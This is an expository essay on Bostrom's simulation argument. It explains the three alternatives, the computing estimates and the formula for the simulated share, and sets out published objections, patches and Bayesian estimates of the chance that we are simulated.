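# Bostrom's simulation argument: how to assess it and what would follow from it

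## Working out what share of people like us would be simulated

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) put forward the simulation argument in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* It goes roughly as follows. A civilization far more advanced than ours would have enormous computing power. It could use a small part of that power to simulate its own ancestors a great many times, in enough detail that the simulated people were conscious. If civilizations often get that far and often choose to run such simulations, then most people with lives like ours are simulated. Anyone who accepts all this needs a reason to think they are among the few who are not simulated.

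Bostrom concludes that at least one of three alternatives is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level reach a posthuman stage, the stage at which a civilization has most of the technology that physical law allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor simulations, meaning simulations of their own past (or variants of it) detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

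The first alternative need not mean that we die out soon. Humanity could stay near its present level for a very long time, or technological civilization could collapse and leave primitive societies behind. The second alternative requires either that almost nobody with the means to run ancestor simulations wants to, or that laws reliably stop those who do. It would not be enough for most advanced societies to find such simulations dull or immoral, because a few rich enthusiasts could run huge numbers of them.

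The simulation argument differs from the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. A person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis by holding that one of the first two alternatives is true. The argument rules out believing both that our descendants will probably run many ancestor simulations and that we are not in one. Bostrom (2025) remarks in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that people often tell him they accept the argument and find it obvious which alternative holds, but that they pick different ones.

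### Earlier versions

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, had already reached the bolder conclusion that our present moment "almost certainly is" a replay of history run by later minds. He estimated that the atoms of one solar system could store 10^30 cities of a million people each. He reasoned that minds with resources on that scale would replay all of human history many times, even if they gave it only a tiny fraction of their attention. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he argued that robots would re-create our world any number of times, while the original exists at most once.

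In *The Physics of Immortality*, the physicist Frank Tipler imagined a perfect simulation of a city, down to every atom, and pointed out that its inhabitants could run no test that would reveal the computer. We can't run one either, so we cannot know that we are not simulated. McCabe (2005), in *Universe creation on a computer*, classes this with traditional philosophical scepticism, alongside the worry that one might be a brain in a vat. That seems right, since Tipler's point gives us a reason not to be certain but no reason to think a simulation likely.

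Bostrom kept Moravec's counting but left open whether civilizations survive long enough to run simulations and whether they would choose to, both of which Moravec had in effect assumed. This is why Bostrom's conclusion has three parts. Unlike the sceptic, he also starts by trusting ordinary science, because the estimates of future computing power come from physics as we observe it.

### Whether simulated people would be conscious

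Only beings that have experiences are counted, so the count depends on a premise about consciousness. Bostrom assumes substrate independence, the view that a computer running the right processes would be conscious, whatever it is made of. He needs only a weak version of this, that copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse, would in fact produce experience. He doesn't need this to be a necessary truth, or to claim that anything which behaves just like a human has a mind. Neurotransmitters and growth factors can matter a great deal, provided that they affect experience only through those computational processes.

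In *Are We Sims?*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart (2014) grants substrate independence for the sake of argument but still thinks that the simulation argument fails. He disputes the further assumption that a computer simulating a brain has a structure like a brain's. Suppose an ordinary general-purpose computer calculates the state of a brain moment by moment and prints each result. We can pair every state of the machine with the brain state it is about to print, and the pairs will come in the right order, but the machine resembles the brain in no other way. It may store the value for one neuron in different places at different times. The contents of a few other registers, together with the stored program, change that value, and the program has no counterpart in a brain.

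Beisbart then poses a dilemma. The machine states that correspond to conscious brain states share no natural physical property. If consciousness depends on being in one of these states, it depends on a wildly artificial grouping of hardware states. If it depends on the hardware's natural properties, we have no more reason to think a computer simulating a brain is conscious than one simulating a galaxy.

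A recent defence, Kanai and Ma's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), distinguishes a system that an observer can interpret as a brain from one that realizes the brain's causal organization. In the second kind of system, the relevant states are real divisions within the machine, and interfering with any of them changes what happens next just as it would in the brain. The paper's toy example has two binary variables that feed into each other. A machine with two registers and the same update rule realizes that organization, because forcing one register to a value changes everything afterwards in the right way. A lookup table that lists the correct output for every history of inputs passes any test from outside, but it doesn't realize the organization because it has no register to force.

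Kanai and Ma prove that if conscious properties depend only on organization of this sort, then anything that realizes a brain's organization shares the brain's conscious properties, whether or not people call it a simulation. They acknowledge that the theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions. It does not show that conscious properties depend only on organization. It also leaves open whether an ordinary stored-program computer could realize a brain's organization, and Beisbart doubts that it could.

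However, he sets aside hardware built to work like a brain, partly because it would be harder to make. That is a weak obstacle for a civilization that can turn planets into computers, so his objection bears more on how simulators would have to build their machines than on whether they could succeed. Substrate independence is still an assumption, and a reader who rejects it can accept a possibility outside the three alternatives, that ancestor simulations may be common but contain no conscious people.

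### The computing power

Bostrom next compares the computation needed for one ancestor simulation with the capacity of one large computer. He gives two estimates of the computation needed to simulate a single brain. Scaling up from a piece of the retina whose function researchers had already reproduced in a computer yields about 10^14 operations per second. Counting synapses and how often they fire yields 10^16 to 10^17. Sensory input adds almost nothing, since the human senses carry at most about 10^8 bits per second.

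Bostrom estimates the computation needed to simulate all of human mental history by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. His footnote gives the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations, but the product is 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, about fifteen times higher.

The slip does not matter, because the available computing power is so large. Bostrom takes 10^42 operations per second as a rough figure for a computer with the mass of a large planet, assuming only mechanisms engineers already understand. Even using the corrected upper estimate of the operations needed, such a machine could simulate about 67,000 complete human histories every second. A mature civilization might own many of these machines and keep them for millions of years.

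These figures cover only brains, not the world around them. Bostrom agrees that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible without radically new physics. But the simulators need only stop the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and represent a distant galaxy in highly compressed form, accurate in the few properties that people can measure from here. They can fill in what someone sees through an electron microscope when that person looks, since people usually can't check it against the unobserved parts of the microscopic world. Computers are an exception because they use unobserved microscopic events to produce results that people can verify, so a simulation might have to model them down to the level of individual logic elements. If something did go wrong, the simulators could edit the memories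 of whoever noticed, or go back a few seconds and run the episode again. Bostrom therefore thinks that objections based on the physical impossibility of a complete simulation miss the point.

Operations per second don't measure the work of designing a simulation. Dustin Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, points out that every such shortcut saves energy but adds design work. Someone has to specify when a missing detail would show, as well as a plausible starting state for the world. Bostrom would leave that work to superintelligent AI, but Wehr replies that there is no shortcut for specifying something so complex. This is a fair reason to doubt that anyone would build a first ancestor simulation, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone would build the millionth, because most of the design work would be done by then.

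### The formula

The premises now combine into a fraction. Bostrom uses these quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach a posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of those posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor simulations, or that have at least some members with both the wish and the means.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs.
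- H is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman.

Each civilization contributes, on average, H unsimulated people. Each ancestor simulation replays a whole such history and so contains another H people, and the average number of simulations per civilization is f_P × f_I × N_I. The simulated share, f_sim, is the number of simulated people divided by the number of all people. H appears in every term and cancels:

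f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose one civilization in a hundred reaches a posthuman stage, one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and each interested one runs a million. Then f_P × f_I × N_I is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. With only a thousand simulations each, the product falls to 0.1 and f_sim to about 9%. When f_P and f_I are small, then, f_sim is close to 1 only if N_I is very large. The computing estimates are meant to support a large N_I, but they show only that it could be immense, not that it would be.

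The formula also shows how small "almost no" has to be. For fewer than half of all people to be simulated, f_P × f_I has to be smaller than 1/N_I. If interested civilizations run a million simulations each, the product has to be less than one in a million. Only simulations with conscious inhabitants count towards N_I, so if substrate independence fails badly enough, f_sim is close to zero whatever the other values are. Because f_sim only describes a population, turning it into a credence about oneself takes a separate premise, which Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle.

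### The flaw and the patches

Cancelling H was a mistake because the two counts need different averages, which may not be equal. The H in the count of simulated people should be the average population of the civilizations that run simulations, while the H in the count of unsimulated people should be the average over all civilizations. Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki reported the problem eight years after the original paper.

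Suppose the universe has contained just two civilizations. A trillion people lived in one, which died out without running any simulations. A billion lived in the other before it became posthuman, and it then ran 100 ancestor simulations. Half of all civilizations became posthuman, and those ran 100 simulations on average, so the formula gives a simulated share of 50/51, or about 98%. But there were 100 billion simulated people and 1,001 billion unsimulated ones, so the true share is about 9%.

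Let r be the average population of all civilizations before any posthuman stage, divided by the same average for those that simulate. If simulating civilizations all run about the same number of simulations, the formula can be corrected by replacing the 1 in its denominator with r. In the example, r is about 500. If r is big enough, all three alternatives can be false together. Most civilizations could become posthuman and all of those could run simulations, yet most people would still be unsimulated.

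Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, offer two repairs and hold that either is sufficient. One is to assume that r is not astronomically large. They set a limit of one million, which they argue is generous. If simulating civilizations typically have at least 100 billion people before they mature, the other civilizations would need to average more than 10^17 people for r to exceed that limit. With 20 billion people alive at a time, that allows five million generations over some 100 million years. They suggest that a species like ours would surely die out or mature sooner.

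The other repair changes who gets counted instead of limiting r. We know something about where we stand in our own history, whether or not that history is simulated. For example, if everyone were ranked by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor, you might be number one billion. Any history contains at most one person with that rank, however many trillions live in it, so a vast civilization that never simulates anything adds no more such people than a small one. This repair needs three assumptions: a good part of the simulating histories contain someone in your position, the histories that don't lead to simulations don't contain vastly more such people on average, and you have no other information showing that you are not simulated.

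Neither patch is a response to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner's separate objection, which Bostrom (2009) had addressed two years earlier in *The Simulation Argument*.

Wehr tried to formalize both patches in predicate logic and found further errors. The most consequential is in the worked proof for the limit on r. The text of the patch allows r to be as high as one million, but the proof allows it to be only as high as N divided by one million, where N is the number of simulations that counts as "significant". Unless N is above a trillion, that is a much stricter assumption. Wehr proves that with the assumption as the text states it, the argument needs

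N > d × k3 × (k1 + k2 + k1 × k2) + k3

Here d is the limit on r, and k1, k2 and k3 are the odds that define "almost no" and "almost all" in the three alternatives. Bostrom and Kulczycki use 99% throughout, so each k is 99. With d at one million, N must exceed about 0.99 trillion.

The second alternative now says that fewer than one posthuman civilization in a hundred runs a trillion ancestor simulations, which is far easier to believe than that almost none runs any. By the corrected estimates of the computation required, one planet-sized computer could finish a trillion in between four hours and six months, but it is hard to say what anybody would want that many for. Wehr objects that the original wording is persuasive because it lets "significant number" mean a modest number when we judge the second alternative and an enormous one in the proof. That seems a fair criticism of the wording,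 though Bostrom and Kulczycki did call N "a given very large number".

On the patch that uses our place in history, Wehr's best point is that a birth rank leaves out too much of what we know. We also know that we live on a single planet, among nuclear arsenals that could wreck it. If such facts are more common in civilizations that die young, then people who share them are rarer in ancestor simulations than the birth rank alone suggests. Wehr therefore makes this possibility a fourth alternative and states a version with humbler numbers. At least one of the following holds:

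- Humanity has at least a 99% chance of destruction before the posthuman stage.
- Most posthuman civilizations run fewer than 200 ancestor simulations.
- You are more likely than not simulated.
- People in our position are more common in civilizations that run fewer than 200 than in those that run more.

Wehr suspects that most posthuman civilizations would run fewer than 200 simulations, because the simulators would gain little and because most people would be appalled at re-creating history's tortures with real victims. If that is right, Wehr's version is trivially true, but the simulated share need not be small, because it depends on the average number of simulations, which a few civilizations that run very many can raise enormously. If one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman, and 99% of those run nothing while the other 1% run a billion simulations each, the corrected formula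 still puts f_sim at 99% with r as high as 1,000.

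## Moving from that share to the odds that you are simulated

Suppose the third alternative is true and 99% of people with experiences like ours are simulated. Could you accept this and still be confident that you belong to the other 1%? Bostrom thinks not, because of what he calls the bland indifference principle. If you know that a share x of people like you are simulated, and you have no information that makes your own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated ones, your credence in being simulated should be x:

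Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Cr stands for credence, SIM for the claim that you are simulated, and the bar for "given that".

The principle requires you to be indifferent only about which member of a population you are, and only while you have no information on the matter. It is weaker than the rule that you should spread your credence evenly over any theories you can't choose between. That rule leads to contradictions because there are usually several ways to divide up the possibilities. The principle is also weaker than the premise of the doomsday argument, which requires us to reason as if we might be living at any time in history even though we know the date.

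Bostrom supports the principle with an analogy. Suppose 60% of people carry a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, and it has no known link to anything you can observe about yourself. Until you take a test, your credence that you carry it should be 60%, even though carriers and non-carriers all have different minds, because none of those differences is known to correlate with the sequence. Bostrom thinks the same holds for being simulated, as long as we can't predict how simulated experiences would differ from unsimulated ones.

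He also imagines everyone betting on whether they are simulated. If almost everyone is simulated and they all bet as the principle recommends, almost everyone wins. Joe Rogan pressed a different suggestion on his podcast in 2019, that we might live before anyone has made a simulation. Bostrom uses the same reasoning against it, since almost everyone would be wrong if they all guessed that they were in such an early generation.

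Finally, if everyone were simulated, you could deduce that you were. As the share of people who are simulated rises through 98%, 99% and 99.9%, your credence that you are simulated should plausibly rise smoothly towards certainty too. This supports a looser claim than the principle that your credence should equal the share, because a credence equal to the square of the share would also rise smoothly to 1. But it counts against staying confident that you are unsimulated when nearly everyone else is simulated.

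The DNA analogy is the most direct support, but it holds only if nothing else you know bears on the question. If the sequence were known to cause black hair, having red hair would be evidence that you don't carry it, however common it is. The betting argument has the same limit, since someone with evidence of belonging to the minority should bet on being in it.

### Weatherson's four readings

In *Are You a Sim?*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2003) grants that conscious simulated people ("Sims") will probably far outnumber humans, but disputes that you should therefore think you are probably a Sim. He treats Bostrom's principle as one case of a general rule that your credence in having any property should equal the share of people who have it. He then looks for a reading of the rule that is both true and strong enough for Bostrom's argument, testing it on Rat, a perfectly rational person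 who is otherwise much like us.

The rule is false if it covers Rat's present credences about every property, because she may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and that she does.

A natural repair is to apply the rule only when Rat doesn't know whether she has the property in question. Weatherson's counterexample starts with an evening when Rat stubbed her toe while drinking vodka, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Let C be the property of having had an experience almost exactly like that. Rat knows she has C, and she is nearly sure that no other human does. Weatherson defines a "suman" as anyone who is a human with C or a Sim without it. Since Rat doesn't know whether she is a Sim, she doesn't know whether she is a suman.

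Almost nobody is a C, so nearly all Sims are sumans and hardly any humans are. If more than 90% of people are Sims, then more than 85% are sumans, so the rule requires Rat to have a credence above 0.9 that she is a Sim and above 0.85 that she is a suman. Her credence that she is both must then be above 0.9 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75. Anyone who is both lacks C, so her credence that she is a C must be below 0.25, even though she knows that she is one.

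Barring any property about which Rat knows something more specific would exclude being a suman from the rule, but it would also exclude being a Sim. She knows that if she is a suman, she is one of the human ones, and that if she is a Sim, she is one of the Sims with C. Weatherson compares this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about contrived predicates such as "grue". Logical form alone doesn't separate the natural properties from the artificial ones, because we can define "human" in terms of "suman" as easily as the other way round.

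On the remaining reading, the rule governs Rat's credences before she considers any evidence about herself. Weatherson finds this reasonable, but it yields Bostrom's conclusion only if her total evidence is neutral between being human and being a Sim. He sees no reason to believe that it is. Having no reason to think that a stubbed toe, for example, favours either possibility is different from having a reason to think that it is neutral.

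Her evidence may also include more than her inner experience. According to externalists about evidence, seeing a table gives you the table itself as evidence. Someone with a perfect simulated experience of a table would lack that evidence. Weatherson concludes that Rat may rationally be very confident that she is human, even if she knows that most people like her are not, but he doesn't claim that rationality requires her to be that confident.

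In a 2004 blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, he adds that you may be able to tell two situations apart when you are in one of them but not when you are in the other. After four martinis you may not notice that you can no longer walk safely down steep steps, but it doesn't follow that after two you can't tell that you still can. Similarly, a Sim's inability to tell that it is a Sim doesn't show that a human can't tell that she is human.

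### Bostrom's reply, and help from Chalmers

Bostrom replied in 2005, addressing externalism, the comparison with brains in vats, and the challenge from grue-like predicates. According to Jonathan Birch's *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2012), Bostrom agrees with Weatherson that the principle is reasonable only as a constraint on credence before you update on your evidence. He doesn't need the other readings, so the counterexamples to them don't affect his argument, but he still has to show that our evidence is neutral.

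His own bets help with the suman problem, because their results distinguish being a suman from being a Sim even if the logical form of the two properties does not. Suppose each person defines "suman" using some experience peculiar to them. Everyone then has their own version of C, and each person is a suman by their own definition only if they are human. If 90% of people are Sims, then 90% would lose if everyone bet on being a suman, and 90% would win if everyone bet on being a Sim.

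Bostrom returned to the limiting case for externalism in 2011, in *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion*, posted on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog. An externalist who really is human could stay certain that she is human while the simulated share rose to 99.9999%, but at 100% she would have to become certain that she is simulated. This pattern of belief is odd but not contradictory, because the share rules out her seeing a real table only when it reaches 100%.

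The philosopher David Chalmers has a better answer in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, the supplement to his 2022 book. Suppose a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have just taken a drug that makes them hallucinate a normal-looking scene. You seem to see a cat, and it really is there. Chalmers thinks you should still be only 50% confident that it is. Likewise, if nine out of ten zoo zebras are perfect holograms, seeing a real zebra doesn't entitle you to rule out that it is a hologram. Most externalists accept that other evidence can defeat the evidence of our senses in this way. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio is an exception. She allows that you might still know you are seeing a zebra, but even she would call the belief unreasonable.

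I think these are the cases an externalist has to explain away. They also fit the structure of Bostrom's argument, which is about what you should believe once you have learned that most people like you are simulated.

Another difficulty is deciding whom to count. In a blog post, Weatherson suggests counting only people whose experiences he can't tell from his own. There may be nobody else like that, in which case the simulated share of that group is zero, assuming that he is human. He thinks he may assume this because Bostrom's argument starts from our ordinary beliefs. But if you are unsure whether you are human, you don't know whether the simulated share of a group containing only you is zero or one. Chalmers argues that your expectation for it should match the share among human-like people in general, unless some feature of your experience is more common among either simulated or unsimulated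 people.

We do have to exclude some simulated people from the count. If you create a trillion of them and none seems to be creating simulations, you know that you are not one of them. Chalmers therefore suggests counting only simulated people whom we did not create, directly or indirectly. The principle still works, but only if other civilizations have made simulations. If we are the only human-like civilization ever to exist, we can learn little about our own origins from the simulated people we create.

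### Selective scepticism

Knowing how many zebras are holograms does not depend on trusting the zebra in front of you. The evidence for a large simulated share, on the other hand, comes from the world whose status is in doubt. Birch builds his objection on this. He identifies three claims that can't all be true:

- **Good Evidence:** scientific evidence supports claims about the fundamental physical limits of computation.
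- **Impoverished Evidence:** your evidence doesn't support any claim that bears on whether you are simulated, such as the claim that you have two real human hands.
- **Parity of Evidence:** you know at least as much about your own physical make-up as about the limits of computation.

To show that advanced civilizations could run huge numbers of simulations, the simulation argument assumes that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computation. To apply the bland indifference principle, it assumes that we lack good evidence about our own physical makeup. Bostrom therefore has to deny that our evidence is equally good in both cases. Birch finds it strange to trust physics about planet-sized computers while doubting that one has physical hands.

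Bostrom could give up Good Evidence and fall back on four alternatives, adding "you are simulated" to the original three. If you are not simulated, the physics you observe is genuine and the original reasoning applies. But the added alternative doesn't imply that most people are simulated. The true limits of computation might be so tight that your simulators need a computer the size of a galaxy just to simulate you.

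Birch argues that this weaker conclusion no longer determines what your credence should be. It would do so only if we added the principle that your credence in being simulated should be at least x even when all you know is that a share x of people are simulated *provided that you are not*. He tests this principle on a modified DNA case, in which you hear that 60% of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. You have reason to trust the 60% only if you have reason to think you are a non-carrier, and in that case you have evidence about yourself and shouldn't rely on indifference.

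He also rejects the idea that the simulators' machines must be at least as powerful as our computers. To make vast computers seem possible, simulators need only give one observer the right experiences, without building or simulating such a computer.

Bostrom answers this kind of objection in his 2025 FAQ by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, reality permits simulations and the third alternative is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computing is sound and the original argument holds. This reply works partly because Bostrom words the third alternative there as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation". If the third alternative is instead that almost all people like us are simulated, as in the formula, our being simulated doesn't make it true. So the reply establishes the four alternatives, which Birch was already willing to consider, but not how confident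 we should be that we are simulated.

In a discussion of Birch's paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called Benja proved that the new principle follows from the bland principle. "If I am not simulated, the share is x" is true in just two kinds of case. In the first, the share is x, and the bland principle gives a credence of x that you are simulated. In the second, the share is something else and you are simulated, so your credence should be 1. Your overall credence is a weighted average of x and 1, so it is at least x.

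Birch joined the discussion, accepted the proof and admitted an error in his paper. He rewrote the principle to include whether your evidence about the share is accurate. He argued that your evidence is much more likely to be accurate if you aren't simulated, so learning that it is accurate should lower your credence that you are. Benja replied that the bland principle already takes account of everything you know. To resist it, Birch would have to find something we observe that most simulated people would not.

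The right credence depends heavily on whether carriers are as likely as non-carriers to hear "60%". Suppose 60 of 100 people carry the DNA sequence, and all 40 non-carriers hear "60%". If each carrier hears a random whole number from 1 to 100, on average only 0.6 carriers hear "60%" too, so anyone who hears it should have a credence of 0.6/40.6, or about 1.5%, in being a carrier. If all the carriers hear "60%" as well, the right credence is 60%.

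Ancestor simulations look more like the second case, because unless the simulators change the physics, the people inside see the same evidence about computing as the original people did. Other simulations may have false physics, but they don't reduce the number of people in the faithful ones. Chalmers argues that if the true limits on computing are much tighter than they look, the most likely explanation for our misleading evidence is that we are in a simulation. He still allows that simulations might take too much computing power, since our physics could be wrong for reasons unrelated to simulation.

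Birch's objection therefore shows that the argument needs an assumption about what simulators would show people, but it gives little reason to expect simulators to falsify the physics of computing when they re-create their own history. The evidence of one's hands remains, and it doesn't depend on how things look.

### Whether a simulated person can build a computer

Brueckner's 2008 objection also depends on what is real inside a simulation. He took Bostrom to expect a huge number of simulated people partly because those people would build computers and run simulations of their own. Brueckner argued that simulated people can't create more minds this way because they only seem to build computers, just as a brain in a vat can only seem to build another brain in a vat.

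Bostrom replies that he said only that simulated civilizations *may* run simulations, and that the count doesn't depend on their doing so. All the computing power comes from base reality. If simulations within simulations make each one need more computing power, the original simulators might run fewer, so the total could go up or down.

Bostrom also rejects the comparison with a hallucinating brain. No program runs when you dream that you are writing one, but when a simulated person writes and runs a program, the underlying computer carries out different operations than it otherwise would, just as it does when she raises her left arm instead of her right. Programmers already use virtual machines, which are programs that imitate a computer, and one virtual machine can run another. The hardware carries out all of these computations. Bostrom says it would be odd if an emulated brain could be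 conscious but an emulation running inside an emulation could not.

Given substrate independence, this answers Brueckner.

### Hands made of bits

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) argues that if we are in a simulation, tables, hands and computers are still real, and they are made of bits. Finding this out would be like learning quantum mechanics, which changed our view of what tables are made of without showing that tables don't exist.

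Chalmers reaches this by breaking the scenario of the film *The Matrix* into three claims: physical processes rest on computation, beings outside our space and time created our world, and our minds lie outside physical space but interact with it. All three could be true and we would still have bodies. He thinks these claims describe the Matrix itself if we add that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world. The claim about minds fits the film, where people's brains are outside the simulation, but Bostrom's simulated people have no such brains because the computer runs their minds too.

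Chalmers also argues from physics in *Reality+*, as he recounts in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024). He holds that photons are whatever plays the role that photons play in our theories, so if patterns of bits play that role, they are photons. The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that we are directly acquainted with spatial properties, and that a brain in a vat is wrong when it attributes them to the things around it. Chalmers replies that relativity has already shown space to be unlike the space we seem to experience, yet we still accept that some people are over six feet tall. In *Skepticism revisited* (2016), Hanley argues from the meaning of words for kinds of things that Chalmers's view doesn't defeat the sceptic.

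If Chalmers is right, Brueckner's premise is false, because a simulated person who assembles a computer has really built one. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Chalmers's view, since it requires only that the program runs.

The consequences for hands are more important. In both Weatherson's externalist defence and Birch's Parity of Evidence, a simulated person lacks hands or tables. On Chalmers's view she has hands and sees them, so having hands is no evidence either way. Birch could insist that his hands are physical rather than digital, but looking at them doesn't reveal what they are ultimately made of. Chalmers's view therefore saves our everyday beliefs from scepticism but removes one of the main reasons for thinking we are not simulated. His case against the externalist doesn't depend on this view, though, because the drug and zebra cases work without it.

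His view also does not restore Good Evidence. A simulated physicist could be right about the electrons in her laboratory and know nothing about the physics of the simulators' world, so the reply to Birch still has to address the two cases separately.

Chalmers's argument also works best for a simulation that tracks every particle. If the simulation fills in microscopic detail only when someone looks, as Bostrom's would, a person would be right that she has hands but wrong about much of what happens inside them.

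## Putting a number on it

If you accept the bland indifference principle, you can estimate your chance of being simulated by subtraction. Your credence that almost all people like you are simulated is 1 minus your credence that at least one of the first two alternatives is true (civilizations almost never mature, or they almost never run ancestor simulations). You should be nearly that confident that you are simulated yourself. For example, if you give the first two alternatives a combined credence of 0.7, 0.3 is left. If "almost all" means 99%, your credence in being simulated should be at least 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.3.

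The probability that we are simulated could be slightly higher, because some people might be simulated even if one of the first two alternatives is true. It should be lower if you doubt substrate independence. For example, someone who gives a further 0.1 to the possibility that ancestor simulations are common but contain no conscious people has only 0.2 left for the possibility that we are simulated.

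Choosing the 0.7 is the hard part. In his original paper, Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, which makes the chance of being simulated about one in three. By 2025 he would say only that the simulation hypothesis has a "substantial probability", partly because a specific number would suggest false precision. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three. Chalmers, after considering what might keep the number of simulated people low, puts the chance at 25% or more.

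These figures should change as we learn more. Bostrom says that if we discovered a hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilization, the first alternative would become more likely and the other two less so. The other two would become more likely, and the first less so, if humanity came close to technological maturity and saw no such hazard ahead.

### Why one calculation gives just under half

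The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, merges the first two alternatives into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs simulations with conscious inhabitants. On the rival hypothesis, a single base civilization gives rise to N simulated realities, some perhaps nested inside others. If there are no simulations, we are certainly in base reality. If there are N of them, we could be in any of N + 1 realities, and only one of those is the base. So

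P(base) = P(no simulations) + P(simulations) / (N + 1)

Kipping gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half. He treats our existence as certain under both, so it doesn't favour either. The result is

P(base) = 1/2 + 1 / (2(N + 1))

With a thousand simulations, the chance that we are in base reality is 50.05%. More simulations bring that chance closer to 50%, but it always stays above, so the chance that we are simulated is always less than 50%.

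The formula is sound, but the one half comes from the prior. With a prior of 0.7 on there being no simulations, the chance of being simulated is about 0.3, as before, and with a prior of 0.1 it is almost 0.9. Treating all hypotheses alike doesn't settle the prior, because an even split between Kipping's two hypotheses gives one half and an even split among Bostrom's three alternatives gives one third. Kipping's claim that one half is the most generous probability anyone can assign to our being simulated holds only for people who start at even odds or lower on there being simulations. He does suggest a reason to start lower, which is that a hierarchy of simulated worlds is a more complex hypothesis than a single physical one.

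Kipping also concludes that if we began running such simulations ourselves, the chance that we are simulated would rise from just under one half to nearly 1. This depends on simulated people commonly running simulations of their own. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) gives an example in which people in base reality create 100 simulated worlds, and the inhabitants of each create 100 more. Of the 101 worlds whose inhabitants run simulations, 100 are simulated, so anyone running simulations should be about 99% confident of being simulated.

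But Bostrom thinks simulators might stop simulated civilizations from using that much computing power. If they always did, only people in base reality would run conscious simulations, so starting one would prove that we are not simulated. Thomas, drawing on the philosopher Peter Lewis, argues more generally that most simulated worlds probably don't contain many simulations. Finding some in ours could therefore be evidence that we are not simulated.

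### The doomsday argument and the weight of numbers

Kipping's assumption that our existence favours neither hypothesis is open to dispute. Anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's own existence and position, can change the weights the two hypotheses start with.

The best-known example is the doomsday argument. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever be born, and that you initially think the two totals equally likely. About 100 billion people were born before you. If you reason as though you were a random draw from all humans who ever live, your chance of having your birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is right and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is. Your rank is 1,000 times more likely on the smaller total, so even odds become 1,000 to 1 in its favour. With the smaller total, about 100 billion births would remain, which is less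 than a thousand years' worth at the present rate.

Someone persuaded by this should put more weight on the first alternative and less on being simulated. But accepting the simulation argument doesn't commit you to the doomsday argument, because the bland principle applies only while you don't know which group you are in. In *Anthropic Bias* Bostrom defends a much stronger principle that implies the bland one, but you can accept the bland principle without it. Peter Lewis accepts the simulation argument and rejects the doomsday argument. Thomas reads him as inferring from the absence of simulations in our world that we are simulated, which doesn't involve birth ranks.

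The self-indication assumption has the opposite effect. It treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more people are in your position, in proportion to their number. In the doomsday case, it first favours the larger humanity by 1,000 to 1. Your birth rank then favours the smaller one by the same factor, which returns the odds to even.

The self-indication assumption favors hypotheses on which more people are in your position, and in the simulation case nothing cancels that advantage. If you are 99% sure that there are no ancestor simulations, you might give the remaining 1% to the hypothesis that there are 1,000 simulated people in your position for every unsimulated one. The assumption multiplies the 0.99 by 1 and the 0.01 by 1,001. The many-simulations hypothesis is then about ten times as likely as the alternative, and your credence in being simulated should be about 91%.

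The Sleeping Beauty puzzle leads to the same conclusion. Experimenters wake Sleeping Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. On the most widely held view, her credence in heads when she wakes should be one third, because only one of three equally likely wakings goes with heads. If you apply the same reasoning to who you are rather than what day it is, you should be almost certain that you are simulated, unless you think large numbers of simulations extremely unlikely. The moderate estimates of Bostrom and Chalmers therefore depend on not reasoning this way, and Bostrom does reject the answer of one third.

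Under the self-indication assumption, a theory of the cosmos that implies a trillion times as many people as a rival theory gets a trillion-to-one advantage before anyone makes an astronomical observation. That seems a good reason not to rely on the assumption to settle whether we are simulated.

If a universe contains infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, the fraction who are simulated is not well defined. Bostrom suggests using densities instead. One takes a sphere in base reality around the computer that would be running our simulation, calculates the fraction of relevant observations inside it that are simulated, and finds the value this fraction approaches as the sphere grows.

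### Thomas's argument from expected numbers

Thomas argues that you are probably simulated even if you think large numbers of simulations are unlikely supposing you are not. He begins by asking what you should believe supposing you are not simulated. In that case, your evidence about computing describes base reality, which avoids Birch's complaint about trusting physics selectively. He counts only people living on minor variants of 21st-century Earth.

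Suppose you would then be 90% confident that there are no simulated people of this kind, and 10% confident that there are 100 for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that your odds of being simulated must be at least as high as this expected ratio, so here they are at least 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

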